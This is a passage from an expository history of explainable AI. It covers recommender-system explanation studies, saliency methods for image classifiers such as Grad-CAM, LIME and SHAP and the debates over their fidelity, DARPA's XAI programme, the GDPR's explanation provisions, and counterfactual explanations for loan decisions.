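In *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished explanations that promote an item, by convincing the user to try it, from those that help her judge accurately how much she will like it. An explanation can be very persuasive and still help her little with that judgment. A shop might sell more books this week with promotional explanations, but its customers will be disappointed if the books are worse than they expected.

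"Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion" (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) reports an experiment with LIBRA, a book recommender, and 34 participants. The participants first rated some books they knew. LIBRA then recommended others but hid the title and author, so participants had to rate each book from 1 to 5 using only the explanation. They then saw the book's full details and rated it again. If the explanation had informed them well, the two ratings should be close.

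Bilgic and Mooney compared three kinds of explanation:

- The keyword explanation listed words from the book's description that had counted most towards the recommendation.
- The influence explanation listed the participant's own earlier ratings that had affected it most. LIBRA found these by removing a rated book from its data and checking how much the recommendation changed.
- The neighbour explanation was the grouped histogram that had come first in the MovieLens study.

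With the histogram, participants overestimated their later rating by about three quarters of a point on the five-point scale. With keywords or influences, the average error was close to zero. The histogram led to overestimates because collaborative filtering recommends books that a user's neighbours liked, so nearly every recommended book has a tall bar for good ratings. The chart therefore doesn't help the user tell a book she will love from one she will merely tolerate.

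An average error of zero doesn't show that people judge well, though. Someone who expects to rate two books 5 and 3, then rates them 3 and 5, has an average error of zero but was off by two points on both. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the first and second ratings were correlated. The correlation was strongest for the keyword explanation, though still modest, and there was almost none for the histogram.

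Participants based their second rating on a fuller description of the book because they had no time to read all of it, and that description could also have misled them. The sample was also small. Even so, the experiment shows that the explanation people find most convincing may be a poor guide to what they will think of a book later, and that researchers who measure only persuasion will miss this.

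### Trust as a commercial goal

Builders of recommender systems had a commercial reason to measure persuasion. Pu and Chen wrote in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces* (2006) that convincing people to buy a recommended item was an important goal of any recommender in online commerce. They compared the recommender to a salesperson and treated trust as a long-term relationship between the customer and the organisation behind the system. The benefits they expected from trust included customers' intentions to buy, to return to the shop, and to spend less effort on choosing.

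The last of these is a benefit only if the recommendations are good. A customer who stops comparing laptops because she trusts the shop saves an hour, but she may not notice if the first suggestion doesn't suit her. If the suggestion was wrong, automation researchers would call this overreliance.

Many shops displayed a ranked list of products with a short "why" note beside each one. To help customers compare products, Pu and Chen instead proposed putting the best match at the top and grouping the alternatives by what the customer would gain and lose. A group of laptops might have the heading "these notebooks have a lower price and faster processor speed, but heavier weight".

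Their program forms the groups by comparing every laptop with the top suggestion and marking each feature as better or worse. A laptop might be cheaper, with a larger screen and hard drive, but heavier and slower, with less memory. The program looks for combinations of up to three differences that many laptops share. It then drops any group that another group clearly beats and keeps up to four of the rest, preferring those that offer large gains for small losses and that differ from one another. Within each group, it ranks laptops by the same balance of gains and losses.

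This explanation describes the available laptops rather than how the system chose the top one, which may be more useful to a shopper who hasn't yet decided how much she cares about weight. Pu and Chen cite earlier work in which support for such trade-offs improved the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 57%. In their own user study, the grouped display was highly effective at building trust and increased people's intention to return and to save effort. These are measures of attitude and intention, so they don't establish that people chose better laptops.

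In a survey of 53 users before the study, people who thought a recommender competent were more inclined to return to it, but not necessarily to buy there. They said they would compare prices on other sites first. They also said that the choice between graphics and text and the level of detail in an explanation mattered little in themselves. A short conversational sentence was enough for a film or a book, but they wanted more detail for a car or a house. These were only stated opinions, but they cast some doubt on the idea that consumers simply wanted pictures.

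### Accepting a painting without trusting the system

Cramer and colleagues distinguished accepting a recommendation from trusting the system that made it. Their recommender suggested artworks based on a user's ratings of other artworks. Unlike collaborative filtering, it compared the works themselves, using properties that museum experts had recorded, such as artist, style and theme. Sixty people each used one of three versions. The first gave no explanation, the second explained why it had recommended each work, and the third showed how certain the system was that the user would find the work interesting.

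People accepted more recommendations when the system explained them, but their trust in the system did not increase. The certainty rating affected neither.

An explanation may help users even when their average trust score stays level. *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008) compared how competent users thought the recommender was with how well it actually performed. The two were related only for users who could see which properties had led to a recommendation. If an explanation raises the opinion of people whom the system serves well and lowers that of people whom it serves badly, the average may not change. That would be close to what Lee and See meant by calibrated trust, but a researcher looking only for higher trust would record it as a failure.

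Builders wanted users to accept recommenders for reasons beyond sales. Cramer and colleagues point out that a recommender needs users' ratings to improve, so its builders have to persuade users to keep providing them. A user who misunderstands how the system learns may also give feedback that makes its suggestions worse. Explanations could help with both problems, which would benefit museum visitors as much as the museum.

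The stakes were also usually low. Someone who watches a bad film loses an evening but learns that the advice was wrong, and can ignore the site if it keeps overselling. A patient who wrongly accepts reassurance about a mole may not find out until it is too late. Acceptance was a fairly reasonable goal for a film site, but that does not make it reasonable wherever machines advise lay people.

### Why, and why not

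Consumer software other than recommenders also made decisions for people. By the late 2000s, researchers were building phones and wearable devices that used sensors to infer what a person was doing and acted on that inference. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied explanations for such devices in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009).

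More than 200 people took part in their experiments. In the more realistic version, a wearable device decided from body temperature, heart rate and pace whether its wearer was exercising. Participants studied examples of its decisions, and most also received some type of explanation. They then took a test without the explanations. A "why" explanation listed the conditions that had led to the decision, such as a heart rate and a pace above certain values. A "why not" explanation listed the conditions that had kept the device from reaching the other decision. Other groups could explore what would produce a given decision, or what the device would do with different readings.

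"Why" explanations helped people understand the device better and trust it more. People who saw "why not" explanations performed adequately but understood the device less well. This is a little surprising, because Confalonieri and colleagues report that people prefer explanations of "why this and not that". The reason may be that in everyday life people ask "why not" when they already have an alternative in mind, whereas these participants received the answer whether or not they had wondered about it.

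The experiment is also a partial exception to the move from rules to facts. The device's explanations consisted of conditions on measured values, as MYCIN's had, and people without technical training learned from them. Consumers can use a rule when it is short and its terms are familiar. These rules involved only three measurements, and most people know that exercise makes the heart beat faster.

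Lim and colleagues tested whether people could predict the device's behaviour, which is more demanding than asking whether they liked it. They did not test whether people could notice when the device was wrong, which matters most for reliance. A person who knows exactly which pace counts as exercise can predict that the device will miss a slow, heavy weightlifting session, but only if she thinks to apply the rule to it.

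### How much of the truth to tell

Commercial explanations were usually very short. Pandora, for example, explained each song recommendation in one sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked whether such simple explanations gave users enough understanding to correct a system's mistakes. They noted that Herlocker and colleagues had deliberately left out more detailed explanations to avoid overloading people.

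"Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right? Ways Explanations Impact End Users' Mental Models" (2013) divided an explanation's fidelity into soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). An explanation is less sound if it replaces a complicated calculation with a simple rule, and less complete if it shows only five of the fifteen neighbours behind a recommendation, even though everything it shows is true.

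Their test system recommended music in two stages. A participant named five artists, and the system searched the listening records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste. It chose 20 artists from those people's favourites. It then took the 25 most popular songs by each artist and ran all 500 through 100 decision trees. The trees used features such as tempo, energy and loudness to predict whether the participant would like a song. The eight songs with the most certain positive predictions became the playlist.

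Seventeen people between 19 and 34, none with a background in computer science, listened to their playlists with explanations on paper. Each person got one of four sets:

| Set | Why this song | Neighbours shown | Confidence shown | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real decision trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
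| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real decision trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but unsound | One feature only, such as loudness | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The single decision tree in the medium set was an imitation like those Trepan had made of neural networks. The one-feature explanation represented the brief notes on commercial sites, such as a film service that explains its suggestions by genre.

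After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant from 0 to 10, based on correct statements minus incorrect ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the sound and complete set of explanations, while most of those with the medium set scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium set to do best and the sound and complete set to overwhelm people.

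Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with the two complete sets named more features that the system really used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). Those with the sound but incomplete set had some of the worst scores. They were shown the real decision trees, but little that explained how the trees fitted into the whole system. One participant said near the end that she was still trying to understand the sheet.

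Oversimplification instead lowered trust. The three lowest trust scores came from people given the complete but unsound explanations. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness but never energy or anything else. She was right to be suspicious, since the system did use other features. But people couldn't tell whether an explanation was unsound or incomplete. Those with the unsound set also rated it as incomplete, although it was the most complete set available.

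With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive, and Kulesza and colleagues presented the study as qualitative. They did not test whether better understanding helped anyone reject a bad song. People who understood the recommender better were slightly less satisfied with its recommendations, so a shop that judged explanations by customer satisfaction might have chosen the wrong ones.

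All 17 participants at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the complete list of features several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. People seem to have filled gaps with the reasons they would have used themselves. Only two people mentioned the confidence figure, once each.

The participants consulted the sheets about particular songs and artists far more often than the general overview of how the system worked. This fits the idea that lay users prefer facts about the case at hand, though the song sheet was also the only one that changed during the session. But half of those who consulted the overview then described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggested showing the particular explanation first and giving the general one on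 request.

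## 2012 to 2018: image classifiers turn the explanation into a picture

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues set a record on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their neural network had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Other researchers soon adopted similar networks and then had to work out why they gave the answers they did. A film recommender could show the ratings behind its prediction, but an image classifier's only input was the photograph, so researchers marked the parts of it that seemed to matter most.

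### Why the network had no rule to show

A rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a dermatologist, and the features a network builds from pixels have no names. A convolutional network, the kind Krizhevsky used, passes small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Later layers apply more filters to those maps, and the last layers combine the results into a score for each category. Training adjusts millions of weights until the scores fit the labelled photographs, and nobody decides what a filter should detect.

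People can sometimes tell what a trained network has learned to detect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a network's operations in reverse to reconstruct the patterns in a photograph that had activated a given feature map. Early layers responded to corners and colours, and later ones to dogs' faces and birds' legs. The photographs that activated one map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

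Even a feature that is easy to name rarely determines the output alone. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. The fifth layer passed 9,216 numbers to the later layers, which could use all of them at once. A decision tree like Trepan's could imitate such a network, but its tests would refer to unnamed numbers like these.

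### Pictures for the people who built the networks

Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures to understand and improve convolutional networks. They examined a network like Krizhevsky's and saw gaps in the patterns its first layer could detect. They shrank that layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, moved them across the image in smaller steps, and got a more accurate network.

They also tested whether a classifier recognised an object or just its surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The test is easy to understand, but the network has to classify the image again for every position of the square.

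Gradient saliency needs only one backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a simple model whose score for a category is a weighted sum of pixel values. In that model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but a weighted sum can approximate it near one particular photograph, much as a straight line approximates a curve near one point:

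S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at the photograph I₀.

Here S is the category score, I is the list of pixel values and b is a constant. Each number in w is a derivative, which measures how fast the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the derivative is 3. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and its brightness on the map is the largest of them, ignoring minus signs.

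Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects, even though they had trained their network only on category labels, not object positions. Their entry in a 2013 contest had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

A derivative describes the effect of a slight change, which can differ from the effect of removal. If a network already gives "tiger" a score near the maximum, making one stripe slightly fainter may not affect the score, so the stripe gets a derivative near zero, even though removing every stripe might change the answer. Integrated Gradients, a later method, adds up the derivatives over a series of images that runs from plain black to the full photograph, then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's value.

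*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Its pictures look cleaner than plain gradient maps but are not necessarily more accurate. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes it as a general limitation of the field that inventors of visualisation methods typically judged their own methods by looking at the results.

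### Grad-CAM

When a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same picture for either category. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted a map that marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". They used the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to meaningful parts of objects and still record where those parts are.

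Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight. It takes the derivative of the category score with respect to every cell of the map and averages them. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative values with zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where A₁ is the first feature map and α₁ its weight.

Suppose a network that detects melanoma has only two feature maps, each with four cells. Map 1 responds to ragged borders, and its four derivatives are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Map 2 responds to smooth skin and has a weight of −0.2.

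| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The overlay would be bright at the top left, faint at the bottom left and blank elsewhere. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and the grid is often 14 by 14. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM can show roughly where a mole's border is but can't trace it. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the Guided Backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

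Grad-CAM's developers used it to find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, which came from an image search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the developers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced set of photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

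Grad-CAM is still in use, partly because it takes little compute. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) produces 14 maps of the same X-ray from one pass through a network.

### LIME and SHAP

Grad-CAM requires access to a network's inner layers. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works with any classifier because it uses only the outputs. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for a simple model that gives similar answers:

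explanation = the model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier and x is the photograph. L measures how much g disagrees with f on the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For photographs, g is a weighted sum with one weight per patch, and Ω rules out any g that uses more than a fixed number of patches. The disagreement is

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. The factor πₓ(z) gets smaller as the copy differs more from the original, so the copies most like the photograph count most.

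Suppose a photograph has two patches, an animal's head and the snow behind it. The classifier's probability of "wolf" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.1 with only the head and 0 with neither. Weights of 0.8 for the snow and 0.1 for the head reproduce all four outputs exactly, so LIME would highlight the snow. A real photograph has many more patches, and no set of weights will fit the output for every combination of visible patches.

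Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that highlighting patches of an image can't explain some behaviour. If a classifier labels every brownish photograph "retro", no patch is responsible. LIME was also slow on images, taking around ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, a large Google network.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, is best known for bar charts. It takes the difference between an output and a baseline, such as the average output, and divides it among the features. Suppose a program estimates the risk of melanoma at 0.1 with no information about a mole, 0.3 given only that the mole is asymmetrical, 0.2 given only that it is large, and 0.8 given both. Asymmetry adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its bar shows the average, 0.4. Size adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its bar shows 0.3. The two bars add up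 to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Such a chart is easier to read when the features have names, as the columns of a medical record do.

### Explaining a photograph with other photographs

An example-based explanation shows known cases instead of marking the new one. Yang and colleagues' experiment used photographs of known leaves in this way. To choose the examples, a program needs a measure of similarity, which the network can provide. The layer before the category scores turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and photographs that the network treats alike have similar lists. The program stores the lists for the labelled photographs and finds those closest to the new photograph's list.

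If only two numbers represented each photograph, a new mole might be at (2, 5) and two stored moles at (2, 4) and (5, 1). Their distances from the new mole are √(0² + 1²) = 1 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the program shows the mole at (2, 4). To show a typical melanoma, it can pick the one with the smallest average distance to the other melanomas. For contrast, it can show the closest mole that turned out to be harmless.

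These neighbours are less closely connected to the output than a recommender's, because an ordinary image classifier doesn't look up stored photographs when it classifies a new one. The program finds the neighbours separately. They show which cases the network represents similarly, but not what makes them similar. Two photographs may be close because both include a ruler, but a patient who sees them side by side will probably compare the moles.

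### Early tests with people

In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including wrong ones for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

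| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell when it should have, which is a better result than a simple rise in trust. But the experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations also help people keep trusting a system that deserves it. The researchers also chose students with training in this kind of fault, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

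Ribeiro and colleagues did test non-experts, but with text. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared two classifiers that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". One relied on accidental cues such as the word "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheist messages. It was 94.0% accurate on messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained without many of those cues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The researchers highlighted the words that had influenced each classifier, and most workers then picked the one that did better on the new pages.

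In another test, crowd workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the classifier was much more accurate on the new pages. This is good evidence that lay users can act on an explanation, but words made the task easier, because anyone who reads English can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. A patient who sees a bright patch on a photograph of her mole may not know whether it should matter.

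Ribeiro and colleagues also asked whether explanations help people decide which individual outputs to trust, the question closest to appropriate reliance. They tested this with simulated users, programs that rejected an output if it depended on words the researchers had labelled untrustworthy.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested visual explanations on lay people. They showed 54 crowd workers explanations from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly better). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

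Guessing would have averaged about zero, so the pictures carried some information about the networks. But every output was right, so the workers had no wrong ones to reject. The two networks differed in structure as well as accuracy, and the workers may have preferred the neater pictures, which happened to come from the better network.

### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, until nothing it had learned remained. If a saliency map explains what the network learned, it should look very different afterward.

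Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. In Integrated Gradients maps, the plus and minus signs on the pixels were scrambled almost immediately. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, so a viewer who saw only the outline would have missed the change.

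In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without any learning. The two looked strikingly similar. The reason is easiest to see in a single-layer network, where a pixel's derivative depends on which filter positions around it are active. The pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

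This result casts doubt on Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment with lay raters, because the experiment used Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the test even though plain Grad-CAM passed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain much of the failure. In an image of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even with a good method. They built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one task, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as a cup of espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

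Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless map can pass the randomization test. The test favors maps that change when the model's layers are randomized, and maps of pure random noise always differ from each other. They also pointed out that when only the last layers are randomized, the earlier ones still filter out the same parts of the image, such as a smooth lake surface, so an accurate map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions that each method had marked as important, they found that Guided Backpropagation identified what affected the output better than plain gradients did.

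These replies make the test a poor way to rank methods, but the problem remains for someone looking at a picture. Binder and colleagues' point about the earlier layers can't fully explain why Guided Backpropagation barely changed when all the weights were random. Many everyday photographs, including a close-up of a mole, have one object in the middle, and Yona and Greenfeld would expect trained and untrained networks to produce similar pictures for them.

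### Fidelity in recent work

Researchers now routinely test new maps by replacing the network's weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that its method selects almost entirely different regions once the weights are random. A map that passes this test depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong places.

The usual way to test a map's accuracy is to delete pixels from the image, starting with those that are brightest on the map. If the map is accurate, the network's confidence should fall quickly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied this test to classifiers that detect manufacturing defects. Grad-CAM's maps were smooth and plausible, but deleting many of the pixels they highlighted had little effect on the output. A method for a different type of network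 highlighted sparse, less attractive spots, and deleting those had a much larger effect.

A sharper map can also be less accurate. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, drew tight shapes around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand. Grad-CAM's maps described the network better because the network was using the whole hand.

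*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of deletion tests depend on the size of the deleted areas and what replaces them. A classifier's confidence may also fall because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that researchers measure fidelity in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to check whether the features' contributions add up to the change in output, a test that some methods pass by design.

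Grad-CAM's ability to distinguish categories is also in doubt. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods in this family produce nearly identical maps for different categories, the problem that Selvaraju and colleagues had set out to fix.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for fairly flexible models, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at telling a user how a model behaves. This doesn't make every SHAP chart worthless, because the proof shows only that such failures can happen. They also found that when a user has a definite question, such as whether a higher income would change the output, running the model on altered inputs can work better.

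The husky experiment also looks less encouraging now. Snow is visible, and the students had just seen two mistakes that pointed to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested several kinds of explanation, including rankings of training examples. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background. Some also pointed to cues that the network wasn't using. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

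A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives a similar demonstration using a network trained on photographs with a planted marker. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lands on the marker every time it is present, and still lands on the same spot in 92% of photographs without it. Someone who knows about the marker can tell from this that the network has learned a shortcut, but anyone else sees only an odd patch of background. The textbook concludes that such tools help "only if you know to check".

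### Readers who cannot check the picture

Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Suppose the patient with the mole has read that a ragged border is a warning sign. When her phone highlights the border, she concludes that the program relied on it. But an edge detector would have highlighted the same border, and the network may have responded to the lighting or to a ruler in the photograph.

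An engineer could test the explanation by randomising the model's weights and seeing whether the picture changes. A dermatologist can't tell from the picture whether it is accurate, but she can examine the mole and reach her own conclusion. The patient can do neither, so she is likely to judge the explanation by whether it looks sensible.

An explanation can also look sensible when the classifier's answer is wrong. In one of LIME's examples, Inception labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this would increase trust in the classifier by showing that the mistake was reasonable. That may be useful to an engineer choosing between classifiers, but it would make a user judging a single output more confident in a wrong answer.

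An explanation can help the patient make better decisions only if it looks different when the output is wrong. A map that mostly traces the outline of the mole will look much the same whether the output is right or wrong.

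## 2016 to the present: research programmes and law name the affected person

Until the mid-2010s, the people who built explanations mostly chose their own audience, such as physicians, film fans or fellow engineers. In 2016 a military research agency and the European Union each stated who should get an explanation, but they chose different groups.

### DARPA's end user

On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a four-year programme. Its announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), called for machine learning systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The word "appropriately" recalls Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) credits the announcement with making "appropriate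 trust" a common phrase among researchers.

DARPA attributed the lack of explanations partly to AI's success. Early programs could show a trace of their reasoning, but they were too expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. The machine learning systems that replaced them performed better but provided less explanation of their decisions. The agency assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Rudin later disputed this assumption for data in meaningful columns.

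The programme was aimed at an "end user" who depends on a system's output. This could be an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue and which are false alarms, or an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle and has to judge when to use it on later missions. When a prospective applicant asked whether this user was a novice, DARPA answered in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user was a domain expert with no expertise in machine learning. The explanation did not have to adapt to how much the user knew.

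DARPA's end user therefore had more in common with MYCIN's physician than with someone choosing a film. DARPA's new requirement was that evaluators measure how well people did their tasks with the explained system and compare the results with those for existing techniques behind a basic interface. According to DARPA, the explanation did not need to persuade anyone that it was correct, as long as it gave an understandable rationale for the machine's decision. A film site would have had less reason to separate explanation from persuasion.

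### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, gives rights to the "data subject", the person whose data an organisation processes. This person may never have used the system that produced a decision about them. In a medical setting, the data subject would be the patient.

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. Article 12 requires plain language, and the regulation's preamble adds that organisations should supplement the words with visualisation for lay readers where appropriate.

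Lawyers soon disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because two passages don't match. Under Article 22, people subject to automated decisions can get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. The preamble lists similar safeguards and adds "an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it doesn't create duties by itself.

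In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that legislators had left the right to an explanation out of the GDPR's binding text, and that people could claim only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought that the phrase "meaningful information" was enough to establish the right. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, summarise their reading as requiring that people without expertise be able to understand the information and act on it.

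The disagreement mattered in practice because a bank could meet a duty to give general information by stating on its website that it considers income, debts and payment history. Every applicant would see the same statement, so a rejected applicant could not learn from it why the bank had turned her down.

### A loan at £45,000 but not at £30,000

Wachter and Mittelstadt then joined Chris Russell to propose the counterfactual explanation, which a company could give whatever the law required and without revealing its model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

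A program finds the statement by searching for an altered application that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the real one. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

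Suppose the bank approves a loan if income minus three times existing debts is at least £30,000. The applicant has debts of £5,000.

| | Income | Debts | Income − 3 × debts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real application | £30,000 | £5,000 | £15,000 | Refused |
| With a higher income | £45,000 | £5,000 | £30,000 | Approved |
| With no debts | £30,000 | £0 | £30,000 | Approved |
| Her neighbour | £45,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 | Refused |

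The statement about £45,000 is true, but she could also have got the loan by paying off £5,000 of debt, which is probably easier than raising her income by 50%. Which explanation she gets depends on the distance function d. Measured in pounds, the debt repayment is the smaller change, but Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that quantity typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, the income change counts as 1.5 and the repayment as 2.5, so the program would tell her only about income.

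The statement is also limited because the £45,000 figure applies only to someone with her debts. Her neighbour earns that much, and the bank still refuses him. She also cannot learn from the statement why the bank weighs debts so heavily, whether that is fair, or whether the same rule will apply when she tries again next year.

In the terms of Kulesza and colleagues, a counterfactual is sound but very incomplete. Its soundness is an advantage over a heat map, because the program can confirm the claim by running the altered application through the model. It also shows the applicant a figure from her own file. If she earns £46,000, she can see that someone has entered her income wrongly, even if she knows nothing about banking. This counterfactual won't reveal a mistake in her recorded debts.

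### Explanations as people give them

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, supported the idea with a 2019 review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. According to Confalonieri and colleagues, he also concluded that people select only one or two causes, and that they explain things in conversation, taking into account what the other person already knows.

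A counterfactual fits the first two findings fairly well, but choosing one means guessing which contrast the person cares about. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her when it accepted her sister, or why it didn't offer a smaller loan. The £45,000 statement answers neither question, which she could point out in a conversation.

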